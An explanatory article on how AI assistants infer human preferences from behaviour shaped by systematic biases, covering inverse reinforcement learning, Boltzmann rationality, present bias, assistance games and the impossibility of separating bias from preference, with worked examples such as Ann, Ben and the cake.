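# When an AI assistant assumes the wrong human biases: inferring preferences from people who make systematic mistakes

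## How does an assistant infer what a person wants?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists have long done this with purchases and commutes. AI researchers took up the problem around 2000 because, for many tasks, nobody can write down a goal that a machine could safely follow literally, but there are plenty of examples of people acting on their own goals. An assistant that learns this way needs an assumption about how what people want affects what they do. The assumption has to account for mistakes, since people procrastinate, misjudge odds and give in to things they had resolved to avoid.

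Suppose a person eats out ten times in a month and orders dessert on seven of those evenings. An assistant that books tables and orders ahead has to infer why. The person may like dessert but sometimes be too full for it. They may prefer to go without but give in when they see the menu. Or they may order sorbet because they wrongly think it contains no sugar. The ten evenings look the same in all three cases, but a helpful assistant would order dessert for the first person, find a restaurant without a dessert menu for the second, and tell the third about the sugar.

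### Reward functions, planners and policies

A *reward function* is a numerical description of what a person wants, giving a value to each outcome or action. A *policy* is a description of what the person does in each situation, with probabilities where behaviour varies: here, dessert on about 70% of evenings. Between the two sits the *planner*, the procedure, errors included, that turns the reward function into the policy. The planner also depends on the world, meaning the options open to the person and what each one leads to. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accordingly treat behaviour as the output of a function with two inputs:

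policy = planner(reward, world)

A *bias model* is an assumption about the planner's systematic errors. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) formally define a person as irrational if, for at least one possible reward function, their planner produces a policy with a lower expected value than the best policy available.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* runs this function backwards, inferring the reward function from observed behaviour and an assumed planner. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Once inferred, a reward function can rank options in a situation the person has never faced, such as a restaurant that offers only fruit, where simply copying the person's policy of ordering dessert seven times in ten would be little help. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement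 Learning*, describe what they believe is the method's largest published application, in which researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

In most technical work, a person's *true preferences* are the reward function that the biased planner is pursuing, and the assistant's job is to serve them. Philosophers and economists dispute whether people have such preferences, but the definition is enough to state the problem. Experiments are difficult because nobody can look up a real person's reward function and compare it with the inferred one. Chan and colleagues explain that researchers who collected behaviour from volunteers would have to infer the volunteers' preferences too, so a wrong assumption about the volunteers' biases would distort both the algorithm's results and the preferences used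 to check them. They therefore simulate people by writing a reward function, adding a known bias, and checking whether an algorithm recovers the reward function. Much of the evidence in this field comes from simulations of this kind.

### The optimal planner and the Boltzmann planner

Most algorithms assume one of a few simple planners, all of which, as Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, put it, essentially amount to treating the person as noisily optimal. To state them one needs a quantity called Q. For a situation s and an action a, Q(s,a) is the total value of taking the action now and acting as well as possible from then on:

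Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward, T(s′|s,a) is the chance that the action leads to the next situation s′, and the sum covers every possible s′. The maximum is the value of the best action a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. Suppose dessert gives the person 4 units of pleasure tonight and takes away 5 units tomorrow through poor sleep and regret. With γ close to 1, the Q of ordering dessert is about 4 − 5 = −1, and the Q of skipping it is 0.

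The optimal planner always takes the action with the highest Q. With these numbers, the person would never order dessert, and if the pleasure were worth 6 instead of 4, they would always order it. Neither case can explain a choice made on only seven evenings out of ten. Rawat and Rust describe the same problem in economic data, where people in identical observed circumstances make different choices that a deterministic rule cannot explain.

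The Boltzmann planner solves this by making better actions more likely instead of certain:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

To turn the right-hand side into a probability, one divides it by the sum of the same expression over all available actions. With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (Q(A) − Q(B))))

This pairwise form is also the usual starting point for reward models, the networks developers train on human comparisons to score a language model's answers.

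The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person's choices approach those of the optimal planner. The table shows how often the person chooses the better of two options.

| Difference in value | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 95% |
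| 2 | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |

In this model, mistakes that lose more value are rarer, which is a large part of its appeal. The table also shows that only the product of β and the difference in value matters, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling the difference.

Given a planner, the assistant can infer what the person wants using Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses: ordering dessert is worth 1 more to the person than skipping it, or 1 less. At β = 1, an evening with dessert is about 2.7 times as likely if the person likes dessert (73% against 27%), and an evening without it counts equally in the other direction. Seven evenings with dessert and three without leave a net four in favour, so the odds are 2.7 to the fourth power, or about 55 to 1, and the assistant is 98% confident that the person wants dessert. If it had assumed β = 3, the same ten evenings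 would have given odds of more than 160,000 to 1. So β, which looks like a fact about the person, also controls how much the assistant infers from each choice.

Economists arrive at the same formula without assuming any mistakes. In Rawat and Rust's version, the person always takes the best option, but part of its value comes from temporary circumstances that the observer cannot see, such as how large the main course was. If those hidden influences follow a Gumbel distribution, an observer cannot distinguish the resulting choices from Boltzmann noise. So when the person departs from their usual choice on some evenings, they may be making a mistake, or they may be deciding sensibly for reasons the assistant has no record of.

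### Errors that point in one direction

Psychologists and behavioural economists have documented many errors that do not look like noise. These are the ones that matter most for reward inference:

| Bias | What the planner gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias, naive | Shrinks delayed benefits and costs when something is available now, and does not foresee doing so | Books the restaurant with the famous dessert trolley, sure of declining, then orders |
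| Present bias, sophisticated | Shrinks them in the same way, but foresees it | Walks further to a restaurant that serves no dessert |
| Short planning horizon | Ignores everything beyond a few steps ahead | Never thinks about tomorrow's tiredness |
| Overconfidence about probabilities | Treats the likeliest outcome as likelier than it is | Orders an espresso dessert at ten at night because sleep will "surely" be fine |
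| Underconfidence about probabilities | Treats unlikely outcomes as likelier than they are | Refuses all cake after a single bad one |
| False belief | Is mistaken about what an action leads to | Orders the sorbet, thinking it has no sugar |
| Loss aversion | Weighs losses more heavily than equal gains | Turns down a new dish that is as likely to be much better than the usual one as slightly worse |
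| Confirmation bias | Gives more weight to evidence that fits an existing belief | Is convinced that dessert never disturbs sleep, and blames each bad night on the pillow |

A separate number, the *present-bias factor* b, represents present bias. It lies between 0 and 1 and is the weight a person gives to delayed benefits relative to immediate ones, so 1 means no present bias. Shah and colleagues illustrate the effect with a standard question about whether you would rather have $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. Most people say they would wait for the $110. Thirty days later, offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, some of the same people take the $100. A factor of 0.8 is enough to produce this reversal. A month ahead, both sums are delayed, so they count as $80 and $88, and the person prefers the larger one. On the day, the $100 counts in full while the $110 still counts as $88, so the person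 takes the $100.

People with naive and sophisticated present bias can behave differently even when they want exactly the same things. In a simulated navigation task that Shah and colleagues built, the naive agent heads for a large reward but stops at a smaller one on the way. The sophisticated agent foresees this temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous path to avoid it.

Most of the other biases can be modelled by changing one term in the equation for Q. Chan and colleagues use this to build a catalogue of biases, with a parameter that sets the strength of each. They model a short planning horizon by stopping the calculation after h steps. For loss aversion, they replace each reward with its logarithm (after adding 1 to its size) and multiply the losses by a factor c. For overconfidence, they raise every probability to a power n and rescale. An outcome with an 80% chance then feels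 like 94% to the person when n = 2, and like 67% when n = 0.5. Confirmation bias fits this scheme less well because it affects how a person forms beliefs, so a model of it has to include the person's learning as well as their choices.

A low β cannot stand in for all of these biases, because it treats a biased person as simply a less reliable one. Suppose the person in the dessert example has a present-bias factor of 0.6. At the table, the 4 units of pleasure count in full and the 5 units of later harm count as 3, so dessert looks better than skipping by 1. With β = 1, the person orders it on 73% of evenings. Noise alone cannot produce that rate if dessert keeps its true value of −1. The person would then order it 5% of the time at β = 3, 27% at β = 1 and 50% at β = 0. Since Boltzmann noise cannot make someone choose the worse option more than half the time, an assistant that sees dessert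 ordered on most evenings and attributes all errors to noise has to conclude that the person prefers dessert.

Shah and colleagues give a similar example based on the *planning fallacy*, people's habit of underestimating how long a task will take. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Anyone who knows about the fallacy will infer that the student wanted to finish on time. If we instead assume that people's errors are random, the student is as likely to have overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later as to have underestimated it and wanted to finish on time.

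The Boltzmann model also treats each choice as independent of earlier choices in the same situation, but people repeat themselves. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who takes route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. If the assistant already knows the commuter's reward function, the model predicts route B on the fifth day with the same confidence as on the first. In some of the environments Laidlaw and Dragan tested, the model was no better than random guessing at predicting what people did.

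Tuning β to the person does help with some biases. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes simulations of people whose biases the learning algorithm did not know about. Fitting β to each kind of person, instead of using a default value, improved the inferred rewards when the simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they were over-optimistic about their chances of good outcomes. The best-fitting β was nearly the same across reward functions for the short-sighted people but varied for the optimists, so a value fitted to the optimists on one task carried over poorly to another. How much tuning β helps seems to depend on the bias, and an assistant that does not know the bias cannot tell whether tuning will help.

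*Misspecification* is a mismatch between how the assistant assumes a person decides and how the person really decides. Skalse and Abate argue that some misspecification is unavoidable outside very narrow domains, because the relation between preferences and behaviour is too complicated to write down exactly. A misspecified model can lead the assistant to treat a sincere preference as a mistake, or the reverse.

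### From watching to assisting

The modern form of the problem dates from 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed an optimal planner and found that many reward functions still fit the same behaviour; for instance, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. Noise became a lasting part of the field with *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which used more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Its model gives each route a probability that rises exponentially with its reward, and otherwise assumes as little as possible (the "maximum entropy" of the title). After training on part of the data, the model predicted at least 90% of the driver's route on 53% of the remaining trips, against 43% for a model that assumed drivers take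 the fastest route. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the machine a participant, in a framework now usually called assistance games.

The taxi model applies the exponential to whole routes, whereas the Boltzmann planner above applies it to single actions. Ziebart and colleagues show that this changes the predictions. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first turn, the route-based model gives each route a third of the probability. A driver who applies the formula turn by turn picks each first turn half the time, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Researchers call both models "Boltzmann rational", and an assistant that assumes one when the driver follows the other has already made a small error about the planner.

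Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning to help someone. First, a robot that inferred a person's desire for morning coffee and adopted the reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself, when it should get coffee for the person. That is easy to fix. The second problem is harder, because the method assumes that the person acts alone while the machine passively observes. People who know that a machine is learning from them will explain things, demonstrate, and sometimes do a task inefficiently to teach it something.

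An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and an assistant share one reward function that only the person knows. Both act in the same world, and each sees what the other does. The assistant begins with a probability for each reward function the person might have and updates those probabilities as the game goes on. Learning and teaching both raise the shared reward, so the assistant doesn't have to be told to learn, nor the person to teach.

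In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to this person and a staple 0.48. Acting alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that watched this with no prior view of the person's tastes would infer a fairly strong liking for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 in the first step to gain 3.2 in the second. To an observer who assumed the person was acting alone, that choice would look like a small mistake.

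In an assistance game, the assistant still needs a model of the person, because it has to know how the person's actions depend on what they want. The original solution assumes that both players act optimally. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to compute solutions that also relaxes the assumption that the human is rational, so the person can be modeled as a biased planner instead. Even so, computing exact solutions while the person waits is still infeasible in general, according to Lazarski and Fisac (2026) in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

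Lazarski and Fisac also show that assuming a more rational person does not always help. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and the person's most informative next move fits both shapes. If the robot starts out giving the right shape less than a one-in-three chance, that move cannot raise its belief in the right shape above one half, however high β is, and the robot goes on to finish the wrong shape. The robot avoids this mistake if it also assumes that the person (the planner) chooses moves in order to be understood. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge earlier work that doubts the usefulness of this extra assumption, because a robot that treats every move as a message may be more easily misled by a person who is not trying to send one.

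## What goes wrong when the assumed bias is the wrong one?

If an assistant assumes the wrong bias, its estimate of what the person wants is off by an amount that does not shrink with more data. A small example with invented numbers shows this.

### Ann, Ben and the cake

Ann and Ben each choose between cake and salad every day at lunch. Cake gives enjoyment u now, and salad gives a benefit of 10 later, in better health. At the table, each of them multiplies the later benefit by their present-bias factor b. Both choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, so

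P(cake) = logistic(u − 10b)

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Ann loves cake (u = 11) and has no present bias (b = 1). Ben likes it much less (u = 6) but has a strong present bias (b = 0.5). The difference in the brackets is 11 − 10 = 1 for Ann and 6 − 5 = 1 for Ben, so both choose the cake at 73.1% of lunches.

Now suppose an assistant knows everything about this situation except u and b. It fixes a value of b in advance and infers u by running the formula backwards. The function that undoes the logistic is the logit, ln(share / (1 − share)), which gives

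estimated u = 10 × (assumed b) + logit(observed share)

The logit of 73.1% is 1. An assistant that assumes b = 0.5 will estimate u = 6 for both people, and one that assumes b = 1 will estimate u = 11 for both. Each is right about one person and wrong about the other. Since the logit of the observed share settles at u − 10 × (true b), the error settles at

error = 10 × (assumed b − true b)

This expression does not depend on the number of lunches. More lunches reduce only the random part of the error, which makes the assistant more confident in the wrong value. Ann's true u is 11, but after 100 lunches, an assistant that assumes b = 0.5 would put it between about 5.6 and 6.4 with 95% confidence. After 10,000 lunches, the range would narrow to 5.96 to 6.04.

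A wrong assumption about b does harm once the assistant starts ordering lunch. The assistant compares its estimate of u with the salad's full benefit of 10 and orders the dish with the higher value. If it assumes b = 0.5, it orders salad for Ann, who loses 11 − 10 = 1 each time. If it assumes b = 1, it orders cake for Ben, who loses 10 − 6 = 4 each time. The table gives the average loss per lunch, compared with always getting the better option.

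| | Assistant assumes b = 1 and serves cake | Assistant assumes b = 0.5 and serves salad | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Ben | 4 | 0 | 2.92 |

In both mistaken cases, the person would be better off with no assistant. Left to himself, Ben at least eats salad at about a quarter of his lunches.

These losses include delayed benefits at full value. Cake is worth 1 more than salad under the weights Ben uses at the table, and by those weights an assistant that brings him salad is refusing him something he wants. Calling his weighting a mistake is a *normative assumption*, an assumption about which behaviour counts as an error.

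A designer can't reliably avoid the problem by looking up the average present bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, which pools 86 studies, puts the average factor at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. In the lunch example, the assistant serves cake whenever it assumes a b above 0.9, so the first figure leads to cake for everyone and the second to salad for everyone. Even the 95% confidence intervals (0.905 to 0.972 for money, 0.643 to 0.857 for other rewards) fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The second figure, which seems the natural choice for food, would still be wrong by 0.25 for both Ann and Ben, in opposite directions. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examined 220 estimates from 28 articles and found that people are present-biased on average, but that the estimates differ substantially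 from study to study.

### Taking impulse for preference

The assistant that serves Ben cake assumes he has no bias. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that online platforms make this error on a large scale, because they infer what users want from clicks and viewing time. The paper compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill it, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

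Kleinberg and colleagues set aside platforms' commercial reasons to keep people watching, and model a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a forward-looking side, "system 2", and the model treats system 2's preferences as the real ones. After each item, system 1 moves straight on to the next with probability p, which the paper calls the content's *moreishness*. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it loses interest, and its interest continues after each item with probability q. By staying, it gives up W, the value of doing something else.

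A session then has two phases. At first the user wants to be there, for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. After that the user has had enough, but system 1 carries on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W. Adding the phases together gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, system 2 stays away from the platform altogether.

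Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8. With no moreishness, an average session lasts 5 items and gives the user a utility of 10. Suppose the platform changes its content and sessions grow to 6 items. If they grew because the content holds the user's interest for longer (q = 0.83), utility has risen to 12. If they grew because the content is more moreish (p = 0.5), utility has fallen to 9. The platform sees 6 items either way. If it keeps making the content more moreish, sessions reach 15 items at p = 0.91, where the user's utility is zero, and any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. The platform's data would appear to show steady improvement until the user suddenly left.

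Treating use as a sign of preference is not always so harmful. If moreish content is also more enjoyable, session length and utility can rise together for a while before they diverge. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising session length gives users nearly the best result available. The two measures can also diverge without impulsive behaviour, for example when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. These are theorems about a simplified user, so they show how a well-meaning platform could go wrong, but not how often real platforms do.

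Conversational assistants can make the same error with requests instead of clicks. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) gives the example of a student who doesn't fully understand the material and asks an assistant to complete a problem set. The paper also lists present bias among the influences on what users ask for. If the student took the course to learn, an assistant that just does the problems has treated a momentary impulse as the student's considered preference.

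Some evidence suggests that language models tend to make this error. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared several models with a large dataset of human decisions. The models treated people as more rational than they were, both when predicting their choices and when simulating them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' expectations resemble our own, because we also expect others to act more rationally than they do. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

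### Correcting for the wrong bias

Adding a bias to the model can help a great deal if it is the right bias. In *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person called Alice who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working takes 1 unit of effort. Finishing brings a later reward, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A fully rational person would either do the task on the first day or never do it. Alice cares about the task but has present bias, and she waits until the last possible day.

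Steinhardt and Evans then compared two models of her. The first assumed that Alice was optimal apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she did the work on the last day, the estimated reward returned to roughly its starting value, because the model now treated the whole sequence as noise. The second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of present bias, and never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

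The same correction can mislead an assistant about the graduate student who missed a deadline because of the planning fallacy. Shah and colleagues consider what happens if the assistant explains this student's behaviour by hyperbolic discounting. It might infer that the student wrote through long nights for the immediate enjoyment, when the nights were only a means to submitting the paper. Shah and colleagues joke that the assistant might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy rewriting it.

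In a less extreme version of this error, the assistant infers the right reward function but gives the wrong kind of help. Suppose a third person at lunch, Cara, enjoys cake as little as Ben does (u = 6) and has no present bias, but wrongly believes that the salad's benefit is only 5. She also takes cake 73.1% of the time. An assistant that assumes b = 0.5 correctly infers u = 6 and correctly serves her salad. But if it told her the salad's true benefit, she would choose cake less than 2% of the time and could order for herself. Ben already knows the true benefit, so telling him would not change his behaviour. An assistant that assumes Cara has Ben's bias will keep ordering for her, when telling her the salad's true benefit would let her choose well herself.

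### Mistaking private information for a bias

Suppose someone eats cake only after a long run, and salad on other days. If the assistant has no record of the running, it may attribute the cake to weak willpower and withhold it after long runs, when cake is the better choice.

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) study this problem in medical records in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records leave out blood pressure, someone using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose badly a quarter of the time. But the records are equally consistent with doctors who always choose correctly, using information that nobody wrote down. Which explanation to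 prefer depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors more, and Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors.

Their method asks how much unrecorded information there would have to be for the decisions to look optimal. It has two stages:

- The first stage runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the recorded data and finds one reward function for all episodes, an episode being, for example, one patient's stay in intensive care.
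- The second stage freezes that reward function and gives each episode its own adjustment to it. The adjustments can raise or lower the reward of particular actions in particular regions of the data. A penalty keeps them as small as possible.

The method uses the average size of the adjustments to estimate how much is missing. Benac and colleagues tested it on simulated navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator, and real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. In the first two, they knew what they had hidden from the algorithm. The percentages below are the share of the experts' actions that each method matched. For navigation, they cover only the places where the hidden information mattered.

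| Task | What the algorithm could see | Ordinary method | With adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one decision | Position, but not the one hidden fact | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two decisions | Position, but not the one hidden fact behind both | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two decisions | Position, but not the two hidden facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
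| Cancer simulator | All but one minor variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The higher accuracy is not very surprising, because the method fits each adjustment to the same decisions it explains. The sizes of the adjustments are more informative. In navigation, they were about the same whenever there was one hidden fact, even if it affected two decisions, and more than twice as large when there were two hidden facts. In the intensive-care data, giving the algorithm a few variables that say little about treatment barely changed the size (13.56, against 13.66 with time alone), while giving it everything on record cut the size by more than half.

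Even with every recorded variable, the ordinary method failed to match more than a third of the clinicians' treatment decisions. An assistant that assumed its records were complete would have to treat those decisions as errors. Benac and colleagues point out that clinicians at the bedside know things the dataset leaves out. However, their method assumes that the clinicians are close to optimal, so it cannot show that they are. If a clinician's bias affected only some patients, the second stage would count it as missing information. If it affected every patient in the same way, the first stage would probably build it into the reward function, as though the clinician wanted it. The method measures how much information would have to be missing if there were no bias, and someone still has to judge whether that amount is plausible.

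The assistant can also know something that the person does not. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An assistant that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk, when in fact they wanted a drink. Similarly, if the assistant wrongly believes that a person could have taken some action, it may conclude that they strongly prefer not to take it.

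### Why accurate predictions can hide the error

Steinhardt and Evans argue that checking an assistant's predictions is a much weaker way to discover these errors than it looks. A learning algorithm improves by predicting what it can observe, which here means people's actions. The reward function is a hidden variable, so the algorithm is not penalised for getting it wrong as long as it predicts the actions correctly. In the lunch example, b = 0.5 and b = 1 predict Ann's choices equally well, so the assistant could not tell which is correct from any number of ordinary lunches.

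The wrong model can even predict better than a nearly right one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring tasks to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but only if it also has the details of the plan right, and a few small errors would bring it below 99%. Choosing the model that predicts better would then favor the one that is completely wrong about what the person wants.

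One objection is that real behaviour contains more clues than this. People read textbooks differently when they are studying for an exam than when they are reading for fun, and a model that includes the exam should predict those details better. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but warn against relying on it. In language modelling, linguistic theory suggested that models with built-in grammatical trees should beat models that treat a sentence as a string of words, but in practice the simpler models predicted better.

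They add that the available data often lack the useful clues. Online services mostly hold short snapshots of many people, which reveal little about anyone's long-term plans. Even a service that follows one person for years records only what happens online. It might log every evening a student spends reading course notes, but not the exam or the internship that followed.

The error shows up when the situation changes. If a short-cut to the goal appears on day 50, the model in which the person loves boring tasks predicts that they will ignore it. In the lunch example, suppose the restaurant adds a fruit tart that Ann enjoys immediately and that the assistant knows is worth 8 to her. An assistant that assumed b = 0.5 thinks cake is worth only 6 to Ann, so it expects her to choose cake over the tart 12% of the time. She would actually choose cake 95% of the time. Offering such choices on purpose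 is one way to tell Ann from Ben.

When an assistant helps, it removes options, adds new ones and takes over decisions, so it relies on its inferred reward function in situations the original data did not cover. It can also cut off the evidence it would need to correct its mistakes. Once the assistant orders salad for Ann every day, she no longer makes the choice, and its records contain nothing to suggest that anything is wrong.

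An experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that testing predictions in new situations is not always enough either. They had algorithms infer rewards from simulated agents moving around a grid, then moved the walls and checked how well each algorithm predicted the agents' next moves. When the agent was optimal, the most accurate of the eight methods predicted 72.4% of moves. It learned the planner and the reward function together, with no initial assumption that the agent was competent. But the best possible plan for its inferred reward function earned only 2.6% of the available reward. Another method, which used an exact and nearly optimal planner, predicted just 25.7% of moves, yet the best plan for its inferred reward function earned 98.1%. Low accuracy is partly an artefact here, since several moves are often equally good. Even so, ranking the methods by prediction accuracy would have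 put a nearly useless reward function first.

The likely explanation is that the errors in the learned planner and the learned reward function cancelled out. Together they predicted the agent fairly well, even after the walls had moved. The reward function failed once the researchers separated it from its planner and pursued it competently, as an assistant would.

Steinhardt and Evans also describe a case that even perfect prediction would not settle. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or is sure he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in many situations, including ones that have never occurred. Steinhardt and Evans nevertheless think that an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments, and they deny that withholding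 them would impose anyone else's values on him. Someone could object that Bob has made his preference clear, and need not disagree with them about anything Bob will do. People judge such cases using their experience of addiction, which is hard to write down as a formal assumption. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning would not find Bob's true values even with unlimited data, and later work turned this limit into a general impossibility result.

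## Can behaviour alone separate a bias from a preference?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot separate a bias from a preference, no matter how much of it an assistant observes. Ann and Ben, who want different things but eat cake equally often, are one example. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem affects every person and every possible reward function. They also argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy in science, does not solve it.

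### Any reward function can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann consider the best case for the assistant, in which it knows how the world works and what the person would do in every situation (the person's policy). It has nothing left to learn by watching. It only has to *decompose* the policy, which means finding a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the policy whatever reward function it receives. Observed behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

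For example, suppose that Ben's choices contain no noise and he orders cake at every lunch. As before, cake is worth 6 to him and the salad's later benefit is worth 10, which he halves to 5 when ordering. Each row of the table explains his behaviour perfectly. The last column shows what an assistant would serve if it adopted that row's reward function and pursued it competently.

| Planner | Reward function | Assistant serves |
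|---|---|---|
| Halves later benefits, then picks the better option | Cake 6, salad 10 | Salad |
| Ignores the reward function and orders cake | 0 for everything | Either |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what Ben does, 0 for anything else | Cake |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what Ben does, 0 for anything else | Salad |
| Halves later benefits, then picks the worse option | Cake −6, salad −10 | Cake |

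The three middle pairs are *degenerate*. A planner that ignores the reward function already contains all of Ben's behaviour, so the reward function can be empty. A planner that always takes the most rewarding action contains nothing about Ben, so the reward function has to list what he does, which makes him perfectly rational. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in that pair makes him a perfect minimiser, who always does the worst thing according to a reward function that penalises his behaviour. The bottom row applies the same reversal to the sensible explanation in the top row.

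Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. The first is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change which behaviour is best. The second arises when different reward functions make the same behaviour best in one environment but not in another, and watching an optimal person in enough environments can resolve it. More environments may not help when the planner could be anything, and here the assistant already knows what the person would do in all of them.

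An assistant that guesses can do a lot of harm. *Regret* is the value lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from earlier work on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function will be at least half the largest regret possible. In the lunch example, if the assistant knows nothing about Ben's tastes, either dish could be completely wrong. Tossing a coin each day halves the worst-case regret, and no strategy does better.

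Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that facts about how things are cannot by themselves establish how they ought to be. Similarly, the assistant must assume something about how well Ben plans before it can infer what he wants from what he does.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Impossibility results like this one can usually be worked around. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, but scientists still make progress by preferring simpler ones. The degenerate pairs look contrived, so one might expect the same preference to rule them out.

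Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying a pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. A few extra instructions turn a program for the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. "Reward 1 if the action matches the policy, otherwise 0" takes about a line, and "pick the action with the highest reward" is a short loop.
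3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant, c, of the simplest pair that fits.

The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of Ben is written as the single character "0" and every other explanation takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "c-reasonable" language, in which making any pair degenerate, or reversing both of its halves, adds at most c to the length of the program. They leave it to intuition how small c has to be.

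Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so the sensible explanation and its exact opposite also have nearly the same complexity. Favouring simpler explanations therefore gives the assistant little help in telling what a person wants from what they most want to avoid.

The argument so far shows that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. It doesn't show that the sensible pair is more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is, but they state this as a conjecture, because a formal definition of a "reasonable" pair would probably solve the whole problem.

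One of their reasons is that a sensible pair has to contain more detail than the policy. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy only has to include the prices people would pay, while a sensible pair also has to specify how much of each price is taste and how much is error.

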